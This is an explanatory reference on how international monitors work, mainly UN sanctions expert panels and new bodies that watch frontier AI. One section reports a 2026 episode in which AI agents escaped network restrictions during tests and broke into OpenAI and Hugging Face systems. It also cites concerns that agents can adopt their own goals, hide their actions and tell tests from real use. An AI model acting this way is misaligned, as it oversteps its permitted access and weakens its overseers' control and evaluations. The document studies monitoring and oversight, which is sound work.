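# International Bodies That Monitor Frontier AI: Their Design and What Their Reports Say

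## What is an international monitoring body, and who watches frontier AI today?

An international monitoring body is a group that several governments, or an organisation of governments, appoint to watch an activity that worries them and report its findings. The United Nations has used such groups since the 1990s to learn who was breaking its arms embargoes and other sanctions. Separate agencies inspect nuclear and chemical plants, and large panels of scientists review research on climate change and species loss. Governments are now setting up bodies for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and their development.

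Every such body has a mandate, the text that creates it and sets out what it may examine, for how long, and to whom it reports. Two teams of equally good experts can write very different reports if one mandate requires names and dates and the other requires a literature review. The people who can rewrite the mandate, decline to renew it or cut the budget also matter.

### Four tasks that people confuse

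Monitoring means gathering information about what has happened and reporting it. A monitor uses whatever sources it can, including field visits, interviews, databases and the files of cooperative governments. It can do this even if nobody has made any promises beforehand.

Verification is narrower and more demanding, because it checks a declared commitment. For example, a state declares how much enriched uranium it holds, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency weigh and sample the material and compare the result with the declaration. This requires a commitment, a declaration precise enough to check, and usually an access right, which is a legal power to enter a site, see documents or test a system without depending on the owner's goodwill.

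A scientific assessment describes what is known about a subject. Its writers weigh published studies against each other and say how far experts agree, but they do not investigate particular companies or governments. Enforcement means imposing consequences, such as a fine, a frozen bank account or a ban on selling a product. Monitors rarely have this power. They report to someone who does, and who may choose not to act.

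Current proposals for AI tend to combine these tasks. In September 2026, a group of 22 countries adopted a declaration on human control of AI. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, they want states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Until states or companies make specific commitments, a new institution would have nothing to verify and could at most monitor.

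### How the Security Council watches its own sanctions

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that abstains does not block the resolution.

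When the UN Security Council imposes sanctions, such as an arms embargo or an asset freeze, the decision binds every UN member. The Council creates a committee of all fifteen of its members to run each set of sanctions. These committees decide by consensus, so an elected member can hold up a decision that it couldn't block alone in the Council, where only the five permanent members have a veto.

The diplomats on UN sanctions committees in New York cannot trace arms shipments themselves, so most committees have an expert panel, a small group of specialists who investigate and report to them. In *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, Kapoor (2024) counted 14 committees in June 2024, ten of them with such support. There were only nine expert bodies because one, the 1267 Monitoring Team, serves both the committee on Islamic State and Al-Qaida and the committee on the Taliban.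 Their mandates usually include collecting information on how states apply the sanctions, investigating alleged violations, keeping details of sanctioned people up to date, suggesting further names and recommending improvements. These usual tasks do not include judging how dangerous a panel's subject is becoming, although individual mandates vary.

The arrangement arose because the Council's sanctions committees, the first of which was set up for Rhodesia in 1968, struggled for decades to tell from their headquarters whether anyone was obeying the sanctions. In 1995 the Council sent a commission of inquiry to investigate breaches of the arms embargo on Rwanda, which, as Kapoor recounts, had gone almost unenforced until then. Four years later Robert Fowler, who had chaired the Angola committee, proposed that experts trace the weapons, oil, diamonds and money of the rebel group UNITA. The panel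 on Angola reported in March 2000 and named private companies and sitting heads of state, in Europe as well as in Africa. Panels for Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia followed, as did a monitoring body for Al-Qaida and the Taliban.

Clément (2025), in *United Nations expert panels*, calls these groups the Council's "eyes and ears" and finds that sanctions worked best where the experts and their committee were both strongly engaged. Clément also describes a decline over the past decade, with fewer panels, fewer resources and more objections from governments, and attributes it to rivalry among the powers. Panel mandates expire unless the Council adopts a new resolution to extend them, so a veto can end a panel. Russia vetoed the extension for the North Korea panel in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April.

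### Three kinds of output, and a test for telling them apart

Suppose a monitor learns that a trading company has shipped 5,000 advanced AI chips to a buyer under embargo. The monitor could write about the shipment in three ways.

A descriptive listing records acts, actors, shipments, models or incidents without judging the overall danger. For a shipment of chips, it would give the seller, buyer, date, route and number of chips, with the evidence for each. A threat assessment judges capability, intent or likely harm and says how the danger is changing. For the same shipment, it might state with moderate confidence that the buyer can now train a model good enough to attack power grids and will probably do so within a year. A scientific synthesis summarises published research and how far experts agree, without investigating cases itself. It would not examine the shipment, but would report what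 studies have found about the number of chips needed to train such a model.

Reports are rarely labelled as one of these types, and many combine more than one. The five questions below help to sort them. This test was created for this reference, and no UN body or AI institute uses it.

| Question | Descriptive listing | Threat assessment | Scientific synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report name particular acts and actors? | Yes, with evidence for each | Often | Seldom, and then from published accounts |
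| Does it estimate with stated uncertainty? | No | Yes | Yes, mostly other people's estimates |
| Does it judge capability or intent? | No | Yes | Capability, rarely intent |
| Does it look ahead? | No | Yes | Through published forecasts and scenarios |
| Does it compare the finding with a threshold? | No | Where one exists | Seldom |

In these questions, stated uncertainty means a probability, a range or a declared level of confidence; a "may" or "could" does not count. A threshold is a level of danger that someone set in advance, such as the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, or the level of skill in biology at which a developer has promised to withhold a model. Saying that a shipment broke an embargo applies a rule rather than a threshold, and a pure listing can do that.

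The questions work better on single findings than on whole documents, and the number of yeses is not a score. They don't always separate a threat assessment from a synthesis, because the answers about capability and the future can be the same for both. The difference is then that a threat assessment presents its authors' own judgement, while a synthesis presents that of the researchers whose work it summarises.

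### Who reports on frontier AI in late 2026

Four bodies report on frontier AI across borders. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) consists of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly. Its reports must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, meaning they may inform decisions but may not tell governments what to decide. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe it as a synthesis of existing research and make no specific policy recommendations. A network of national AI institutes, with ten members including the European Union, works on how to test models. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), announced the network's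 first joint guidance. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It is the only one of the four whose requests for developers' documents are backed by law.

These bodies cover the four tasks unevenly. The UN AI Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* both do scientific assessment, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel. The network has moved towards technical work. It used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as part of a change of focus. The AI Office is a regulator for one region. None of the four checks whether an international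 commitment is being kept, and none has the standing job of a sanctions panel, which investigates violations in the field and names those responsible.

The closest thing to such an investigation so far is *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued in September 2026. It concerns an episode between May and July of that year in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The summary accompanying the brief names both companies, gives the months and describes what the agents did, so the answer to the first question is yes. The brief contains no estimate of the probability or timing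 of a severe loss of control, so the answer to the second is no.

The brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI fairly clearly covers capability and intent. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), raises the concern that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The brief describes possible trajectories without predicting them. Neither the summary nor the press release measures the episode against an agreed level of danger. The Panel drew on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and wider research, as is usual for a synthesis. The brief names facts as a listing does and includes some of the judgement found in a threat assessment, but without the numbers.

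The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, gives more detail about the future than about individual companies. Its summary says that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, but it does not name the companies. Bengio and colleagues drew on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute for scenarios and forecasts, and they consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

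The answer to the fifth question is no almost everywhere in AI, because an international monitor has no common threshold to measure against. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted in its preliminary report in July that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that the developers define these thresholds themselves, with no standardised evaluation or outside verification.

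### How far the older record applies

The AI bodies have almost no track record. The UN AI Panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and published its first report four months later. Sanctions monitors, nuclear and chemical inspectors and climate panels have published reports for decades, including some that governments delayed, weakened or ignored. A reader can compare what those bodies were allowed to say with what they said, and see what happened when a powerful state objected.

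Much of this carries over to AI because it has little to do with the technology. A panel on AI faces the same questions as a panel on diamonds: who picks the experts, who pays them, who sees the draft and who can end the mandate. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies advising governments depend on a fragile balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that they lose authority when that balance is upset. Oweke says this balance made collective action possible on climate change and biodiversity while it lasted.

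The comparison is weaker in three respects, beginning with ownership. Nuclear inspectors deal mostly with governments, which run or license the plants, whereas frontier AI belongs to companies. According to the UN AI Panel, the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Those companies make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Some laws now require disclosures, but government experts still see mainly the test data that developers choose to share, and the companies have largely designed the methods used to evaluate them.

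Sanctions panels, however, have always investigated private firms, as in the Angola report, and did so with little cooperation from them. But those firms were helping someone break a binding embargo, whereas a laboratory that trains a more powerful model breaks no international rule. The embargo gave the monitors a legal basis to investigate and obliged other governments to act on what they found.

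AI also advances quickly between annual reports. The UN AI Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows about three to eight times in a year. Scores on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Slow procedures make the lag worse. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, said in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that the Panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. That rule is sensible for a new body that needs trust, but it favours older evidence. The OpenAI episode unfolded during the months when the Panel was completing and releasing its preliminary report, and its account of the episode came out on 21 September.

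Measurement is also less stable than in the older fields. A store of uranium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present. Both the Panel and Bengio and colleagues report that AI models can increasingly distinguish a test from ordinary use, so a good result in an evaluation may be weak evidence of how a model behaves outside it. A right of access would therefore help an AI monitor less than it helps a nuclear inspector, for whom it solves much of the problem.

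The last weakness is that no treaty on frontier AI sets obligations for a monitoring body to check. UN sanctions bind all members, and nuclear inspectors work under agreements that states have signed. Frontier AI is covered only by national and regional laws, voluntary company policies and diplomacy. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reports that in September 2026 the two leading AI powers agreed to a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but not to a slowdown. At the General Assembly that month, US President Donald Trump said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that in November UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless asked member states to create a multilateral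 framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within the next year.

The Security Council could in principle create a monitor without a treaty, as it did for Angola, but none of its expert panels has ever targeted a permanent member. The United States and China are both permanent members and could veto such a monitor. Their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the two countries hold 75% and 15%, respectively, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

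## How are UN sanctions monitors appointed, paid and bound?

The Security Council creates an expert panel in a few paragraphs of a resolution. It asks the UN Secretary-General to set up the panel, fixes its size, mandate and end date, and sometimes says where it must work. The panel on Somalia, for example, works from Nairobi. Most terms last about a year.

Governments use renewal votes to argue over what a panel should look at. In 2026 the Council unanimously extended the Taliban part of the 1267 Monitoring Team's mandate for twelve months. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes 12-Month Extension of Monitoring Team Supporting Taliban Sanctions Committee* (2026), the United States praised the team's analysis of human rights violations and the plight of women and girls. Russia replied that attention to human rights would distract the team from its main task, and welcomed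 the lack of changes to the mandate.

### From the resolution to the letter of appointment

The Council seldom says which specialists it wants. Officials in the UN Secretariat, the permanent staff who work under the Secretary-General, decide after consulting Council members. According to Kapoor, they keep a roster of candidates, ask governments and former experts for names, and advertise posts. A typical advertisement asks for an advanced degree and ten years of relevant experience, at least three of them in the field. The officials also try to balance gender and region, with limited success. As of 2020, women made up 36% of the experts selected.

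The Secretariat then sends a draft list to the sanctions committee, where any of the fifteen members can block a name without giving a reason. One of Kapoor's interviewees called this the key filter and said objections usually come from permanent members. Once no objections remain, the Secretary-General appoints the experts in a letter to the Council's president. The United Nations' *Letter dated 2 September 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025), which names the members of a renewed panel, is one page long.

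Recruitment can start only after the Council has authorised a panel, and the panel's end date is already fixed by then, so any delay in recruiting shortens the investigation. LeBrun and Rigual (2016), in *Monitoring UN Arms Embargoes*, found that some experts with one-year mandates had only seven or eight months to investigate.

### Why the experts are consultants

The Secretariat hires and pays the experts as consultants, usually for one year at a time. They serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from any government. Hiring them as consultants rather than staff is supposed to keep them independent of the UN as well. Staff members have superiors and careers to protect, and their employer needs good relations with governments, including some that break embargoes, so a consultant should find it easier to publish findings that embarrass the UN or those governments.

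In return, experts go without many of the benefits that UN staff receive. UN rules set experts' fees at "the minimum amount necessary to obtain the services required", and people with similar experience reportedly receive different pay on the same panel. Experts get no paid leave or medical insurance. Several complained about their terms to the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions, which Australia, Finland, Germany, Greece and Sweden sponsored. According to one submission in the review's *Compendium* (2015), the UN guaranteed to help evacuate experts from danger, but at the experts' own expense. According to another, the UN staff who accompanied experts in the field travelled on better terms than the experts.

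The Secretariat said during the review that it had no trouble attracting good people, since all of its more than 70 expert posts were filled. That is weak evidence, because filled posts don't show who decided not to apply. Experts interviewed by LeBrun and Rigual thought the supply of qualified arms specialists was shrinking, partly because of the pay and the short contracts.

The experts have limited legal protection as "experts on mission" under a 1946 convention. It shields them from arrest and detention, and from legal action over what they say, write or do during the mission. Their papers are inviolable. The protection extends only as far as the work requires, and the Secretary-General can waive it. Experts carry a certificate stating that they are on UN business, because only officials receive the UN travel document.

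Two members of the group of experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo died during fieldwork in Kasai in 2017, and a UN board of inquiry concluded that militia members had murdered them. Experts told the high-level review that they bore much of the risk of such work themselves and that the UN owed them a proper duty of care.

Short contracts also make it hard for a panel to retain what it learns. Departing experts write a final report and the Secretariat archives their material, but LeBrun and Rigual heard repeatedly that newcomers rarely met the people they replaced. For years experts could add files to the shared database only when they were in New York. A later system allowed remote access and stored documents, but it didn't help anyone trace patterns across weapons, shipments and suppliers. Much of the continuity comes from long-serving Secretariat staff, so panels depend on the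 organisation that their contracts are meant to separate them from.

Experts must reapply when a mandate is renewed, and they can serve on one panel for at most five consecutive years. An expert who writes something damaging about a committee member may therefore need that government not to object to their reappointment months later. The contract protects experts from pressure by a permanent employer, but it gives the fifteen governments on the committee a regular opportunity to punish them.

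### Evidence without the power to compel it

Expert panels have no power to summon witnesses or demand documents. They send letters through the Secretariat, visit the region, interview suspected violators, and search databases and social media. States often ignore their requests. The DPRK Panel, which monitored the sanctions on North Korea, reported in 2016 that about 40% of its requests to governments remained unanswered. Reports are therefore more likely to include violations that a cooperative government can see and wants known than violations documented only in an uncooperative government's records.

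The closest thing to a common evidentiary standard comes from a working group of Council members. The Council set up the group in 2000 under pressure from elected members. According to Security Council Report's *Sanctions Implementation* (2007), the group's members failed to agree for more than five years, largely because of the positions of various permanent members. Its report, S/2006/997, appeared in December 2006.

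S/2006/997 describes expert panels as independent and "non-judiciary", so they are not courts and need not prove a case as a prosecutor would. It asks them to do four things:

- identify their sources as far as possible;
- corroborate their findings through credible sources;
- offer those they name as violators a right of reply;
- explain their methods in the report.

One scholar whom Kapoor cites says the resulting level of proof is close to a "preponderance of evidence", meaning that a claim is more likely true than false. The UN's lawyers reportedly advise panels to support each allegation with two independent, verifiable sources, but it is unclear how consistently panels do so.

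The standards have little legal force. The UN Security Council took note of them "with interest" in *Resolution 1732 (2006)* and asked its subsidiary bodies to take note as well. Even so, most panels now explain their methods. Some have gone further. The panel on Sudan, for example, began to attach a confidence level, agreed among its members, to each statement that someone had broken the sanctions. Those levels show how sure the experts are that a violation took place, not how dangerous it was.

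The high-level review recommended that panels develop firmer evidentiary standards with other UN investigative bodies, starting from the 2006 report. Some experts welcomed clear published methods because governments might then share more information. Others feared that panels would lose flexibility and independence under broad standardisation. A permanent member of the Council disagreed with the whole exercise. It thought the 2006 report had already dealt adequately with every relevant issue (Bird, 2017, *Identical letters dated 21 June 2017 from the Permanent Representative of Australia*).

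Naming people is the hardest part of the standard to apply. A company that appears in a panel's report can end up in the databases banks use to screen customers, even if no committee ever puts it on a sanctions list. Warning the company beforehand gives it a chance to correct a mistake, but also time to hide assets or destroy evidence. The *Compendium* therefore recommended different procedures for states and private parties. Panels should discuss draft conclusions with any state they intend to name, and print its objections if the dispute continues. They should give the names of suspected individuals and companies to the committee in confidence rather than publish them. Panels still routinely name private parties in public. If they stopped, their reports would lose much of the detail that made the Angola panel's report so influential.

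### From the draft to publication

Some panels draft their reports together, while others leave the writing to one person. One expert acts as coordinator for slightly more pay. By one estimate, that role can take up 40% of the expert's working week, on top of a full load of investigations. Personal conflicts can wreck a report. In 2011 three members of the Sudan panel resigned over what they described as bad management, incompetence and a lack of neutrality, and then released their own unofficial report.

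Panels usually send their committee confidential monthly updates, a report halfway through the mandate and a final report at the end. One of Kapoor's interviewees said that neither the committee nor any single government can order a panel to change its text. Governments can press for changes in other ways, however. Secretariat staff edit the text and advise on presentation. Some experts thought this editing weakened their wording, while several others said they had always kept control of their content.

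The committee chair then forwards the report to the president of the Security Council, and the midterm and final reports usually become public as UN documents. For example, the United Nations' *Letter dated 8 December 2025* (2025) transmitted the 1267 Monitoring Team's sixteenth report on the Taliban. Two months later, the committee on Islamic State and Al-Qaida had no chair, so the Council's president formally addressed the United Nations' *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) to the Council's president. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), elected members had sent the five permanent members a proposed list of chairs for 2026 by October 2025 but received an answer only in late December. A report can still be forwarded without a chair, as the February letter shows, but the committee lacks the person who would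 normally lead its discussions with the states concerned.

### The DPRK Panel and the 1267 Monitoring Team

These two teams were more like each other than like most panels. Both worked from New York, while most other experts work from home, and both dealt with threats that the permanent members considered important to their own security. They differed in their duties and in what outsiders could learn about their members. The table draws on Kapoor's account of both teams in mid-2024, shortly after the DPRK Panel's mandate ended.

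| | DPRK Panel | 1267 Monitoring Team |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Eight | Ten |
| Nationality | Always one expert from each of the five permanent members | Names apparently not public |
| Main duties | Gather and analyse information on how states applied the sanctions, especially on violations | Similar work on sanctions, plus case studies of its own choosing and reports on how the threat is changing |
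| Money | UN regular budget | A trust fund that takes voluntary contributions from states |

The permanent members held seats on the DPRK Panel under an informal understanding from 2009, when the Council negotiated the resolution that created it. That left three seats for other countries. The experts were supposed to serve as individuals, but the rivalry between their governments carried over into the panel. They reportedly clashed over whether to document wrongdoing, perhaps for later prosecutions, or to gather information neutrally. The United States added to the confusion by briefing the panel on how best to work without inviting its Russian and Chinese members. Experts may step aside when their own country comes under suspicion, but they are not required to.

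Outsiders cannot check the mix of nationalities on the 1267 Monitoring Team, although one of Kapoor's interviewees said that permanent members always have nationals on the counter-terrorism and non-proliferation bodies. The team's mandate expressly covers the changing threat from Islamic State, Al-Qaida and the Taliban, and some Council members have called the team analytical rather than investigative. It depends heavily on national agencies for information. To preserve those relationships, it does not publish assessments of individual states, including how well they apply the sanctions.

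### What arms-embargo monitors told researchers

LeBrun and Rigual did their study for the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva. They interviewed 28 people between July 2015 and January 2016. Seventeen had served on expert panels, 12 of them as arms specialists, and the other 11 were outside specialists and UN staff. The interviews lasted about an hour and followed a questionnaire of more than 30 questions. The study focused on the embargoes covering Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia and Sudan, and excluded sanctions with a nuclear component, such as those on North Korea.

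When asked which of five problems was most pressing, the experts most often chose recruitment, with obstacles to their investigations a close second. Several valued diplomacy, investigative skill and teamwork above technical knowledge, which a newcomer can partly learn on the job. One said that groups with personality problems fall apart. Some wanted panel members to help choose their colleagues.

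Panel members' opinions of the Secretariat depended on when they had served. Those who had worked only on panels between 2009 and 2012, or had since left the roster, remembered obstruction over travel and money. One said that the Secretariat wanted to avoid controversy, while panels were "designed to dig up the dirt". More recent and more experienced members saw large improvements, including training and, from 2013, annual meetings of all the panels. Members still could not move money between budget lines or use it to obtain information.

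Some states under embargo generally cooperated with the panels, while others obstructed them outright, and some governments detained panel members. Countries that had supplied weapons sometimes ignored requests to trace them. One UN peacekeeping mission provided a large share of a panel's data on ammunition, but mission staff elsewhere stopped experts from photographing weapons.

The most serious claims concerned independence. According to the interviewees, one sanctions committee wanted a panel to investigate only non-state armed groups. When the experts found leads pointing to government officials and said they would pursue these, they were refused travel authorisation and support. LeBrun and Rigual could not verify such accounts from public sources, but took them seriously because several experts made similar claims.

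The experts' ratings suggest that such interference was not the norm. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), they gave their highest average score to control over the text in their own field and their lowest to states' response to their findings. The high score for control may simply mean that most experts kept control of their text while a minority met real interference. LeBrun and Rigual instead explain it by saying that the experts were comparing problems with one another, but the question asked them to rate their own experience. The sample is small, and the researchers found many of the experts through professional networks. They did not survey the governments and committees that the experts criticised.

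### Who should choose the experts?

Some experts told the high-level review that the Secretariat's role in selecting and evaluating them weakened their independence. They thought the officials on selection panels could not judge specialised expertise. The Secretariat also wrote the selection criteria without the committees, so it decided what kind of panel each committee would get. Experts believed that the UN staff assigned to help them reported on their performance, while the experts had no formal way to report on the staff. One expert said the Secretariat had refused, without consulting the committee, to pay for a panel to attend a seminar, although only the committee had the authority to direct the panel's work.

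The main argument for having the Secretariat choose experts is that the sanctions committees would otherwise do it. Some of the governments consulted thought the permanent members already had too much influence over appointments, and letting each committee pick its own experts would give them more. Under the consensus rule, fifteen governments would have to bargain over every name. A central office can apply one standard of merit to all panels and check for conflicts of interest. It can also use yearly interviews, which some experts resent, to remove people who do poor work. UN auditors concluded in 2018 that the support for panels was adequate and effective, although they found the briefings for new experts inconsistent.

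The complaint about evaluation is stronger than the one about selection, because the UN could improve evaluation without letting governments make the appointments. The review proposed a system for assessing both the experts and the Secretariat's support for them, using structured feedback from the experts. Nine years later, Kapoor found no sign of a standard system for evaluating experts.

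## Do sanctions monitors list violations or assess threats?

The DPRK Panel mostly listed violations, while the 1267 Monitoring Team mostly assesses threats, because the two were given different duties.

### What the Council asked for

In resolution 1874 of 2009, the Security Council told the DPRK Panel to "gather, examine and analyze" information on how states applied the sanctions, "in particular incidents of non-compliance". Each new round of sanctions then gave the panel more to check. According to the United Nations, the renewal that Russia vetoed in March 2024 would have extended the mandate to the measures in seven further resolutions. The draft (UN Security Council, 2024) also recalled the methodological standards for sanctions monitors' reports. These instructions did not require the panel to say whether North Korea was becoming more dangerous.

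Resolution 2734 of 2024 requires the 1267 Monitoring Team to give its committee "comprehensive, independent reports" every six months, covering the threat as well as the sanctions. The Council has long wanted threat assessments. The United Nations' *Monitoring Team Reports*, a list that goes back to 2002, includes separate papers on the threat from Islamic State and the Al-Nusrah Front (2014) and on the terrorist threat in Libya (2015).

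The UN Secretary-General writes a parallel report on Islamic State and attaches the team's latest report to it. The Council wants the Secretary-General's reports to "demonstrate and reflect the gravity of the threat", as the United Nations recounts in one of them. An author who thought the threat had become minor would find it hard to comply. This request does not apply to the team's own reports, and the team does report declines. In February 2026 it wrote that Islamic State's attacks in Iraq were at an all-time low and that the threat from its Somali branch had fallen significantly.

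### The DPRK Panel's last report

The panel's final report came out on 7 March 2024 and ran to more than 600 pages, most of them annexes of photographs, satellite images, shipping records and letters. Its chapters were arranged by what the sanctions covered, starting with the nuclear and missile programmes, then ships and banned cargoes, then arms, sanctioned people and workers abroad, and then finance. A shorter part covered the unintended harm that sanctions do to civilians.

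A typical entry in the shipping chapter concerned a single vessel. The panel gave the vessel's name and registration number, the dates and places where it loaded or handed over cargo, the images or tracking data that supported the claim, and the companies that owned or managed it. The panel also recorded which governments and firms it had written to and whether they had answered. Its recommendations were also tied to particular measures, such as asking ship registries to look out for vessels sailing under a false identity.

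The report did more than list violations. In the first chapter, the panel described North Korea's capabilities by covering what the country had built and tested, including at least seven ballistic missiles launched during the reporting period. In the finance chapter, it said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion in total. It also cited one government's estimate that malicious cyber activity brought in about half of the country's foreign currency. But the panel did not judge how likely North Korea was to use its weapons or which of its activities mattered most.

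### The 1267 Monitoring Team's reports of 2026

The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) covers late June to mid-December 2025. It opens with a chapter headed "Overview and evolution of the threat", followed by surveys of five regions, which together take up 104 of its 139 numbered paragraphs. Eight of the twelve paragraphs in the sanctions chapter describe weapons that the groups have acquired or want. The travel ban and the asset freeze have one paragraph each, in which the team only counts requests for exemptions. The team does not accuse any named company of breaking the sanctions.

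The passage on Bamako, the capital of Mali, is typical. JNIM, Al-Qaida's affiliate in the Sahel, began to block the city's fuel supplies in September 2025. The team described how JNIM put fighters on the highways from four neighbouring countries, destroyed hundreds of tankers, and lost two of its senior men to Malian forces. It then reported member states' views on JNIM's capability, intent and likely next steps. They thought JNIM was unlikely to overrun the city soon, because it lacked the capacity to occupy it, but would probably continue the blockade to force the government to negotiate.

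Most names in the report have either a reference number from the sanctions list or the words "not listed" after them. In many paragraphs, this label is the only visible connection to sanctions.

In its three recommendations, the team asked its committee to question states about the radicalisation of minors and let the team study it further, to remind states of their commitments on ransom payments, and to invite internet and satellite companies to explain how they prevent misuse of their services. The thirty-eighth report followed in August 2026. According to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, its recommendations dealt with the real owners of companies, space for digital-currency details on the sanctions list, and restoring the report's word limit. The last recommendation suggests that the team had lost some of the room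 it needs to explain its judgements.

The table applies the five-question test to the final DPRK Panel report and the team's thirty-seventh.

| Question | DPRK Panel, March 2024 | 1267 Monitoring Team, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report name particular acts and actors? | Yes, with much of the evidence in annexes | Yes, but usually without published evidence |
| Does it estimate with stated uncertainty? | Seldom | Sometimes, with ranges for numbers of fighters; elsewhere only "likely" or "may" |
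| Does it judge capability or intent? | Capability, in the chapter on weapons | Both, throughout |
| Does it look ahead? | Hardly | Often, but without dates |
| Does it compare the finding with a threshold? | No, though it applied legal limits such as the yearly cap of 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum | No |

Neither team had an agreed level of danger to measure against. This matters more for the 1267 Monitoring Team because it claims to describe change. In February 2026, the team wrote that terrorist groups had become better at using AI, mainly for propaganda, but that this "did not represent a step change in capability". In August, according to Business Today's *UN links Delhi's Red Fort blast that killed 11*, the team reported that terrorist operatives were increasingly using AI tools, including ChatGPT, to research bomb-making and targets. Because the team had not defined a step change,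 readers cannot tell whether this was one.

### How governments' claims become the team's judgements

The team explains its method in three sentences near the end of the thirty-seventh report. The team relies on the contributions and assessments of member states. Reliable data, such as the number of fighters in a group, are hard to obtain. Where possible, the team gives either the states' consensus or the range of their views.

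The team's wording roughly indicates how much support a claim has. "Member States assessed" implies broad agreement, "some Member States" implies a division, and "one Member State noted" marks a claim with a single source. When the team writes "was assessed" or "reportedly", it doesn't indicate the source at all. "Some" is also imprecise, since it could mean two governments or twelve. Readers can't tell whether several governments reached a view separately or all read the same intelligence report.

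A precise figure may also come from a single government. One member state told the team that the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, had paid Al-Qaida's branch there about 250,000 Saudi riyals, or $65,000, as a reward for an attack. The team published the sum but did not publish the evidence or name the government, which might have its own interests in Yemen.

When states disagree, the team usually prints both views without choosing between them. For example, some states confirmed that Abu Musab al-Barnawi, a West African jihadist leader, had died in April 2023, while others maintained that he was alive and still overseeing media operations. Some reported that the Baloch Liberation Army, an armed group in Pakistan, shared training camps with Islamic State's regional branch, while others saw no association between the two groups.

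The team words its reports most carefully when they cover disputes between India and Pakistan. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. ETV Bharat's *TRF Published Photo Of Pahalgam Attack Site, Twice Claimed Responsibility* recounts that the team's thirty-sixth report set out three states' views on the attack without naming the states. One said the attack could not have happened without the support of Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, a group based in Pakistan. Another said that The Resistance Front, which had claimed the attack and then withdrawn its claim, was the same organisation as Lashkar-e-Tayyiba. The third rejected both views and called Lashkar-e-Tayyiba defunct.

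The team is blunter when no government defends a position. For example, it recorded the Taliban's claim that Afghanistan harboured no terrorist groups and added, "No Member State supported this view."

Attributions can change between reports without much explanation. In February 2026 the team wrote that one state had linked Jaish-i-Mohammed, another group based in Pakistan, to a bombing at the Red Fort in Delhi, while a second state considered that group defunct. In August the team connected the bombing with Al-Qaida's South Asian branch instead. Business Standard's *UN report attributes Red Fort blast to Al-Qaeda unit, flags regional threat* (2026) quotes the August report as saying the attack was "officially attributed" to that branch. Business Today quotes the same sentence with "initially attributed", which makes the finding sound provisional rather than settled. Neither version identifies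 who made the attribution.

The team often gives the size of a group as a range because governments supply different figures and nobody can count the fighters directly. It put Al-Qaida's branch in Yemen at 2,000 to 3,000 fighters, Islamic State's Somali branch at 200 to 300, and a group in northern Mozambique at 250 to 350. Estimates also depend on who is counted. The Allied Democratic Forces, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, had an estimated 2,000 members including families, but only 600 to 700 fighters.

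The team attaches no probability to these ranges, so they are not confidence intervals. They may run from the lowest government estimate to the highest, in which case a group could seem to grow only because another government had contributed an estimate. The upper figure for the Yemeni branch is 50% higher than the lower one, so a real change of several hundred fighters could easily go unnoticed.

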